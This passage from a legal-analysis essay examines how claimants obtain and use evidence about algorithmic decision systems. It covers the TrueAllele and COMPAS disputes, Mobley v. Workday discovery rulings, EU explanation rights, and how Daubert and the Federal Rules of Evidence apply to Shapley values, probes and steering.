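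A New Jersey appeal court granted access to the same program's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The judges noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The defence could also cite FST, another DNA program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. Descriptions of the method did not reveal this omission.

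The FST audit is a good answer to the reasoning in *Chubbs*, but the defence had it only because a federal judge had ordered the release of FST's code in an earlier case. Most defendants have had no comparable evidence, or have failed to persuade the judge. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Running the program on samples of known origin may often test its accuracy better than reading its code, as a prosecutor could fairly argue, but it catches only the errors that arise in the samples chosen.

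### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

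Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check how COMPAS had calculated the scores, because the scores described groups and not him, and because COMPAS used his sex as a factor. The state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. On secrecy, the justices held that he could see the scores, check the answers and criminal record used to calculate them, and rely on earlier studies that had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. Loomis could have corrected a wrong entry in his file this way, but he had no way to object to the weight COMPAS gave a correct entry, because he didn't know that weight. The justices accepted the use of group data because the score was only one of the things the judge considered.

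Loomis and the state disagreed about how the program used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise a man's score. The state said that it used sex only to compare each defendant with others of the same sex, which could lower a man's score because men reoffend more often than women. The justices did not settle the dispute. They held that including sex made the scores more accurate, which served both defendants and the courts and was not a discriminatory purpose. They added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

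The pension scheme in *Manhart* violated Title VII even though its predictions were accurate, but Title VII did not apply to a criminal sentence. Loomis also did not bring an equal protection claim, so the justices did not apply the stricter test for sex from *Craig v. Boren*. Their point about reliance is less convincing. If COMPAS did add points for being male, a judge who relied on the score relied on sex without knowing it, and Loomis had no way to find out whether it added them.

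The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings in any report that contains the scores. Among other things, the warnings must mention that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data and that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The warnings are meant to make judges careful, but a defendant still can't find out whether any of these problems affected his own score.

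### When the company says a person decided

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, sued the insurer State Farm for subjecting Black customers' claims to more scrutiny. They cited a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm admitted that it used almost two dozen automated tools, some to route claims and some to help spot possible fraud, but said that its employees handled each claim individually.

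This defence could also prevent the lawsuit from proceeding as a class action. To sue as a class, claimants need a question that can be answered for all of them at once, and the Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that a policy of leaving decisions to individual managers does not provide one. If State Farm's employees do decide for themselves, Huskey and Wynn may have to sue individually, and few homeowners can afford experts to examine two dozen tools. An expert could test the defence by comparing the tools' recommendations with employees' decisions, but would need the company's logs.

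Saying that humans make the decisions doesn't always protect a company in a lawsuit. UnitedHealth says that its nH Predict model only guides decisions about care after a hospital stay. But UnitedHealth promised in its policies that clinicians would make those decisions, so patients who allege that it used the model to overrule doctors have been able to proceed with a breach of contract claim.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

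The most important American test of these questions is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and never got one. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. His CV lists Morehouse College, which his lawyers say could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models can infer race from a link to Morehouse, but this does not show that Workday's tools do.

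Mobley sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let him pursue disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a lenient standard and did not decide whether any discrimination took place. Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates, but Lin pointed out that its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also held that whether the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage is a question common to all those applicants, however much weight each employer gives the results, whereas State Farm argues the opposite about its claims handlers.

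Public filings reveal little about how the tools work. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advert and the application, compares them, and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests people for open positions. These descriptions don't show whether a college, a graduation year or a gap in employment affects the result. The claimants allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

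The plaintiffs have had trouble finding out more, partly through their own doing. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, but by January 2026 their lawyers had not subpoenaed any of them. Judge Lin wrote in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

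The more serious setback came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarise her decisions:

- Workday could keep its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
- Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them.
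- Workday did have to produce reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler accepted that the bias tests had "probative value". But attorney-client privilege protected them, and unlike a trade secret, privileged material does not become available because the other side badly needs it. If its lawyers run the tests, a company can therefore learn that its tool harms a group and keep the results from the people harmed. The rule has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if every result could end up in court. When the claimants eventually subpoenaed customers for the applicant data, some told them to ask Workday.

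In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also accepted new allegations about proxies for disability, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. She struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring because the claimants did not have permission to add it.

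The claimants asked in September to represent nationwide classes. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday's main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), start with a lack of evidence that its tools ever scored most of these people. Workday also says the claimants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contained no ages. Finally, it says applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools as from nearly 500 that had not.

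The last argument is weak. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports the claimants' figures of over 356 million applications and over 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 13 applications for every offer. Most applicants to any employer will be rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. The useful comparison is between the success rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer, and nobody can make it without knowing the applicants' ages. The missing ages are a gap in the claimants' case, whoever is to blame. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

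### How much access a test needs

Claimants often ask for source code or a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many of the tests that matter need neither.

| Question | What an expert needs |
|---|---|
| Does changing an input change the decision? | Queries, meaning the chance to run the model on altered applications |
| Which inputs contributed to one person's score (marginal Shapley values)? | Queries and a sample of other applicants |
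| Do groups get different results? | Decisions and group membership for many applicants |
| How well does a feature reveal group membership? | Applicants' features and group membership |
| Would another model do as well with a smaller disparity? | Records of past outcomes, group membership and computing power |
| Did the software score this applicant? | Logs |
| What do a language model's activations reveal, and what happens if they change? | Weights, or a supervised way to read and alter activations |

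Sometimes an applicant can test the model without anyone's permission. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. According to the complaint, the company's software rejected an applicant who then sent in the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview.

For a claim about a hiring system, Cen and colleagues suggest that the minimum may be queries, information about how the employer uses the system, such as its prompt, and possibly a sample of applications with the identifying details restored. The prompt matters because the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only once the prompt described a realistic employer. Cen and colleagues use this kind of minimum in a three-part test for judges:

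1. Compare what each side has. Stop if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. Divide the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company, and do the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic facts of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
3. Let the company propose an alternative, such as supervised testing. It must be equally useful for proving the point and must not have a lower ratio than the request.

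They measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access in some other way, and risk by the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. With invented figures for the lender, the second step might look like this:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: queries and a sample of applications | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5 |
| Source code | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.6 |
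| Records of all past borrowers | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | 20 |

Under the test, a judge would sensibly refuse the request for the source code. But the judge would grant the request for all the records, because they would be expensive to recreate, even if a sample would prove the claim just as well. Cen and colleagues expect the third step to correct such overestimates. Read literally, it can't do so here, because the lender's obvious alternative is the minimum, which has a lower ratio. A judge would do better to ask how much the material adds to the proof, as existing rules on relevance and proportionality allow.

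Some data suggest that claimants succeed more often when they have access to evidence. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among those that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of this difference. The coding may also contribute, because borderline cases counted as having access if the claimant could make a specific, testable allegation, which is easier in a strong case. Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs before they sue, without seeing inside it.

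### The European right to an explanation

Under the EU's GDPR, anyone subject to a qualifying automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" without filing a lawsuit. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

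The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. They suggested the company might satisfy this by saying how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to what someone would learn by querying the model, except that the company chooses which change to describe.

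Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger them. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An independent body therefore reviews the material even if the customer doesn't know what is in it, which avoids much of the American Catch-22.

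But the right covers only automated decisions, so a company can again argue that a person decided, although the 2023 *Schufa* ruling makes this harder when lenders rely heavily on a score. The right also covers only the customer's own case. An applicant in postcode 1 could learn that the invented lender would have approved her at an address in postcode 0. To show that the postcode stood in for her group, she would need data about the other 999 applicants, which the right of access does not cover.

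## How evidence about features fares in court

An applicant who has obtained the lender's records, or permission to query its model, still has to turn what they learn into evidence. In an American federal court, the judge decides whether to admit it, and then the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides how much of it to believe.

### What a judge admits

Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives "relevant" another meaning. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable, even slightly, and if that fact matters to the case. Predictive relevance involves the same comparison, except that the fact in question is whether a borrower will default.

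Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a language model's decisions depend on race. An expert then trains a probe that recovers race from the model's activations. If such probes succeed on 95% of models that use race in their decisions and 90% of models that don't, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 31%.

Another expert changes only the names on applications and finds that decisions shift against one race. If 90% of models that use race would produce this result and 5% of other models would, the same formula gives an 89% probability that this model uses race. Both findings are relevant under Rule 401, but a civil claimant must show that her claim is more likely true than not, and only the name test meets that standard. Under Rule 403, a judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs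 its value. A judge could exclude the result of a probe that succeeds on nearly every model for this reason.

Expert witnesses must also satisfy Rule 702. Before 1993, many courts admitted a scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accepted it, a standard named after the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. Then came *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which families blamed birth defects on the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested five factors:

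- whether anyone can test the method or has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control its use
- how widely scientists in the field accept it

The families still lost. The appeal court that took the case back excluded their experts because they had done their research solely for the lawsuit, nobody had peer-reviewed it, and they had not explained their method.

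According to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, 2025), a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made it explicit that judges must resolve doubts about the reliability of expert testimony. Some people had thought this was the jury's job because of a remark in *Daubert* about "shaky but admissible evidence." The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge should also check that the expert does not overstate what the method can show.

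Excluding expert evidence can end a case before anyone discusses whether a feature was justified. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued Kaplan, an education company, over its use of credit checks in hiring, which the agency said screened out more Black applicants. The agency's expert did not know the applicants' race, so he had five people judge it from driving-licence photographs. In 2014 a federal appeal court upheld the exclusion of his analysis, largely because nobody had shown that this method worked. The agency lost, and the judges never had to decide whether credit history was relevant to the jobs.

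Some state courts still use versions of *Frye*, but this does not make their rulings more predictable. Cen and colleagues point out that the judges in California and New Jersey who disagreed about TrueAllele's source code both applied standards based on *Frye*.

### Disputes over missing variables

Long before machine learning, judges heard experts argue about which features to include in a statistical model. The experts modelled an employer's or a court's past decisions, usually with a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. In *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the federal judges' manual on science, Rubinfeld (2011) warned about omitted-variable bias, the same effect that gives postcode its coefficient in the invented lender's model.

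In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service claimed that it paid them less than white colleagues. Until 1965 the service had kept its Black staff in a separate branch. A regression that accounted for education, job title and length of service found that Black employees earned $331 less in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. An appeal court rejected the regression because it did not include every measurable factor that might affect pay. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that leaving out a variable normally affects how convincing a regression is, not whether it is admissible, although a regression could be so incomplete as to be irrelevant.

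The justices also noted that the employer had listed other influences on pay without trying to show that they would explain the gap. Under the formula for omitted-variable bias, a missing factor would explain the gap if its effect on pay, multiplied by its average difference between otherwise similar Black and white employees, equaled $395. For instance, if each point on a performance scale was worth $500 a year, Black employees would have had to score 0.79 points lower on average.

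*Bazemore* is still good law, but the 2023 amendment gives defendants a better argument for excluding an incomplete regression. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center list whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations among the factors judges have considered. A judge might exclude an analysis of the invented lender's refusals if it ignored savings, which the lender had asked about.

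Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied unsuccessfully on a study that examined some 230 variables in more than 2,000 murder cases. The study, by David Baldus and colleagues, found that defendants charged with killing white people were sentenced to death in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for those charged with killing Black people. After Baldus accounted for 39 non-racial variables, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

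The trial judge found the study unconvincing, partly because he thought that even the largest model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. He had misread a statistic called r², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, which was between 0.46 and 0.48. Suppose a model divides cases into two equal halves, with an 84% chance of a death sentence in one and 16% in the other. Each forecast is 0.34 away from the average of 0.5, and the variance of a fifty-fifty outcome is 0.25, so

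r² = 0.34² / 0.25 = 0.46.

Yet someone who used this model to guess the outcome would be right 84% of the time.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion required McCleskey to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose. Powell wrote that employment cases such as *Bazemore* were different, because a different jury decides each capital case and weighs different facts.

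That distinction would help an applicant suing over an automated decision, because the same software scores everyone. Statistics about the lender's 1,000 decisions are direct evidence about the rule applied to her, but they don't show that anyone at the lender intended to disadvantage her group.

### Controlling for a tainted variable

An expert can also hide discrimination by including a "tainted" variable, one that the discrimination in dispute has already affected. The regression in *Bazemore* compared employees with the same job title. If the service had kept Black employees out of the better jobs, that comparison would have missed the part of the pay gap that came from job titles.

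Suppose the lender's staff rate each applicant's character as good or poor. They give a good rating to 60% of applicants outside the protected group and 40% of those inside it. The lender approves 90% of applicants with a good rating and 10% of those with a poor one, whatever their group. It therefore approves

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of others, and

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of group members.

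A regression that includes the rating shows no effect of group membership, while one that omits it shows a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups. Both results would be the same whatever caused the ratings to differ, but whether the decision was discriminatory depends on that cause.

| Share of the difference in ratings that comes from bias | Approval gap due to bias | Finding with the rating included | Finding with the rating left out |
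|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 0 points | 16 points |
| Half | 8 points | 0 points | 16 points |
| All | 16 points | 0 points | 16 points |

The experts in the 2018 Harvard admissions trial disagreed about whether to include the personal rating in their models. Harvard's staff based this rating on sources such as essays, recommendations and interviews, and gave Asian American applicants lower ratings on average than white applicants. Peter Arcidiacono, the economist who testified for Students for Fair Admissions, left the rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had influenced it. He found that Asian American applicants were at a disadvantage. David Card, Harvard's economist, included the rating because it also captured qualities that the other data missed, and found no significant disadvantage. Both left out Harvard's overall rating, since staff could openly consider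 race when giving it.

Judge Allison Burroughs, who heard the case without a jury, treated both approaches as reasonable and informative. She thought recommendations from teachers and school counsellors might explain part of the difference in personal ratings. In 2019 she found that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans, and an appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because the university openly used race in admissions, so it did not need to decide which economist was right.

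Burroughs's approach makes sense if, as in the table, the two models give the lower and upper limits of the effect. But a claimant who bears the burden of proof loses if the lower limit is zero and no other evidence decides the question in her favor. She would do better to investigate the rating itself, for example by having new raters assess the same files with names and other signs of group membership removed.

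Baker, in *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role*, proposes letting an algorithm choose variables by how well they predict, so that experts have less freedom to pick convenient ones. His example is securities cases, where experts estimate how a company's share price would have moved without an alleged fraud by comparing it with similar companies. This works well when the purpose is prediction. In a discrimination case it could make matters worse, because a tainted rating can be an excellent predictor of the decisions it influenced. An algorithm would keep the lender's character rating, and the analysis would then show no effect of group membership.

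### The judges' manual and the stalled rule on AI

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* gives federal judges guidance on such questions. Its fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, according to Dechert's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*. The manual's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, 2025) gives much of its advice as questions, such as whether a confounding variable has influenced a coefficient, what the rival hypotheses are and how many tests the expert has run.

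The number of tests matters especially in audits of AI. If an expert tests 20 irrelevant features separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The problem gets much worse when a language model proposes hundreds of possible influences, unless the expert corrects for the number of tests and reports the ones that found nothing.

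The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, also added guides on computer science and artificial intelligence to this edition. The *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, 2025) gives judges four sets of questions they should be able to answer about an AI system in its context. In *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, Dellefave (2026) expects judges to apply existing rules, including Rules 401, 403 and 702, to AI evidence. He also expects discovery about algorithms, training data and possible bias to shape what evidence judges admit.

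Those rules have a gap when somebody offers an AI system's output as evidence without an expert. For example, Rule 702 would not clearly apply if a technician who knows only which button to press presented the result of a facial recognition search. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, but the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes the comments as mixed in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed a rule yet.

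The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert. Under its explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, judges should usually find its reliability unproven, though studies showing a low error rate could make up for this. Judges would also consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

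Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years away from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Rule 707 would have little effect on most discrimination claims, because the claimant is challenging the model's output, not offering it as expert opinion. It could matter if a lender offered a chart of feature attributions in its defense without calling an expert to present it. If an expert presented the chart, Rule 702 would already apply.

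### Attribution and steering under *Daubert*

A judge applying *Daubert* needs to know exactly what an expert wants to prove, because a tool that is reliable for one claim can be useless for another. An expert might offer Shapley values to show that the lender's model uses postcode, or steering to show that a language model treats Black applicants worse.

**Testing.** Two experts who compute exact Shapley values with the same model, reference data and convention for hidden features should get the same results. Either can then check the conclusion by changing the postcode and running the model again. The other side can test a steering result by shifting the activations by the same amount in unrelated directions. If those shifts reverse just as many decisions, the original result is weak evidence about race.

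**Peer review.** Shapley values have a large published literature, and the lender's lawyers will have read the criticism in it. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems are a strong reason to exclude an expert who uses an attribution to predict how a higher income would have changed a score, but a weak reason to exclude one who claims only that the model uses income. Steering has a shorter published record, and a judge would want to know whether reviewers have examined the particular procedure. *Daubert* does not strictly require publication, since a sound method may be too new to have been published.

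**Error rate.** An expert can make the calculation error in a Shapley value very small, but the error rate that matters is how often the expert's conclusion is wrong. Shapley values did poorly by that measure in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. For steering, the judge would need to know how often the method finds unequal treatment in a model that treats everyone alike. The detection rate that Arcuschin and colleagues measured for their automated search reflects how many influences it missed, not how often it reported false ones.

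Shapley values are vulnerable to challenge in court because no binding standard specifies whether to use marginal or conditional values, and an expert could choose after seeing both answers. Someone using steering can likewise choose the layer, direction and strength. Experts can reduce this problem by committing to their choices in writing before they see the model, and by reporting how the result changes under other choices.

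**General acceptance.** Many data scientists use SHAP to inspect models, but that doesn't mean they accept it as proof of discrimination. Researchers accept that steering can change a model's behaviour, but they disagree more about what a large artificial change shows about ordinary decisions.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar leap in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed it on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed cancer after scientists injected them with massive doses. The justices held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large. Tripathy and Buckmann's pushes were also far larger than anything a change of name produces, so a lender's lawyer could use *Joiner* against an expert who relied on them. The expert would have a good answer if the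 experiment were repeated with pushes of the natural size and they still changed decisions.

Courts will probably accept marginal Shapley values when an expert uses them to show that a model relies on an input, but they will probably reject steering when an expert uses large pushes to show that a model treated a real applicant worse. Karvonen and Marks's edit is more promising than steering because it removes a difference that was affecting ordinary decisions, though an expert would have to show that it removed race and not something correlated with it. But in most cases, testing the model with changed names or postcodes would be more persuasive than any of these tools and easier for a jury to understand.

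An expert whose method passes the court's test for admissibility can still overstate the result. Suppose the expert testifies that the model gives an applicant a different score when only her postcode changes. A judge can admit that statement, and the lender can check it. If the expert instead says that the model refused her because of her race, the expert is also making claims about what postcode stands for and what the law counts as a reason.

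### Matching the proof to the claim

The most reliable test in the world does not help a claimant if it proves something her claim does not require.

| Claim | What the claimant needs to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, with the protected characteristic as an input | The decision used it | Decisions that change when only that input changes; logs and code |
| Disparate treatment through a proxy | The company chose the feature because of the group | Emails, design documents, warnings that the company ignored |
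| Disparate impact | A particular practice causes a disparity | Results for each group, with and without the practice |
| EU direct discrimination | The decision relied on a protected characteristic or one inextricably linked to it; intent is unnecessary | Tests of reliance; data on how closely the feature matches the group |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral criterion puts the group at a particular disadvantage | Results for each group, or other evidence of the disadvantage |
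| Inaccurate reasons in a US refusal letter | The letter did not give the main factors the lender actually scored | Queries, marginal Shapley values, the scoring rules |

An American applicant who shows that a lender's model relies on postcode has not yet proved disparate treatment. Because the model has no intentions, she needs evidence that the people who built it or kept using it intended to discriminate. An internal report that warned of the effect on her group would help, although people can know about an effect without intending it. For a disparate-impact claim, she may not need to examine how the model works.

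A Title VII claimant must identify the practice that causes the disparity, but if she can show that the parts of an employer's decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", she may challenge the whole process as one practice. Congress added this exception in 1991, and it suits machine learning well. A hiring model with 300 interacting inputs has no separate rule for each one, and if the employer deleted one input and retrained the model, others could reproduce its effect.

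Attribution methods give each input its own share of a model's score, but they don't separate the process that produced the score. If a gap in employment counts against an applicant only when she is also over 50, a Shapley value will split the effect between the two inputs, even though neither would have hurt her alone. An employer has a stronger argument that the parts can be separated when the model simply adds up points, because each input then makes its own contribution. The argument is also stronger when the employer uses several tools in sequence, because an expert can then compare the groups' success rates before and after each one.

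EU law can shift the burden of proof to the company much earlier, sometimes because outsiders cannot tell how it reached its decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The women could not tell how the employer had calculated anyone's supplement. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system is this opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. By the same reasoning, if women earned less on average under pay-setting software that nobody could explain, a European employer would lose unless it proved that the software did not discriminate, while an American claimant would have to pay an expert to find out how the software works.
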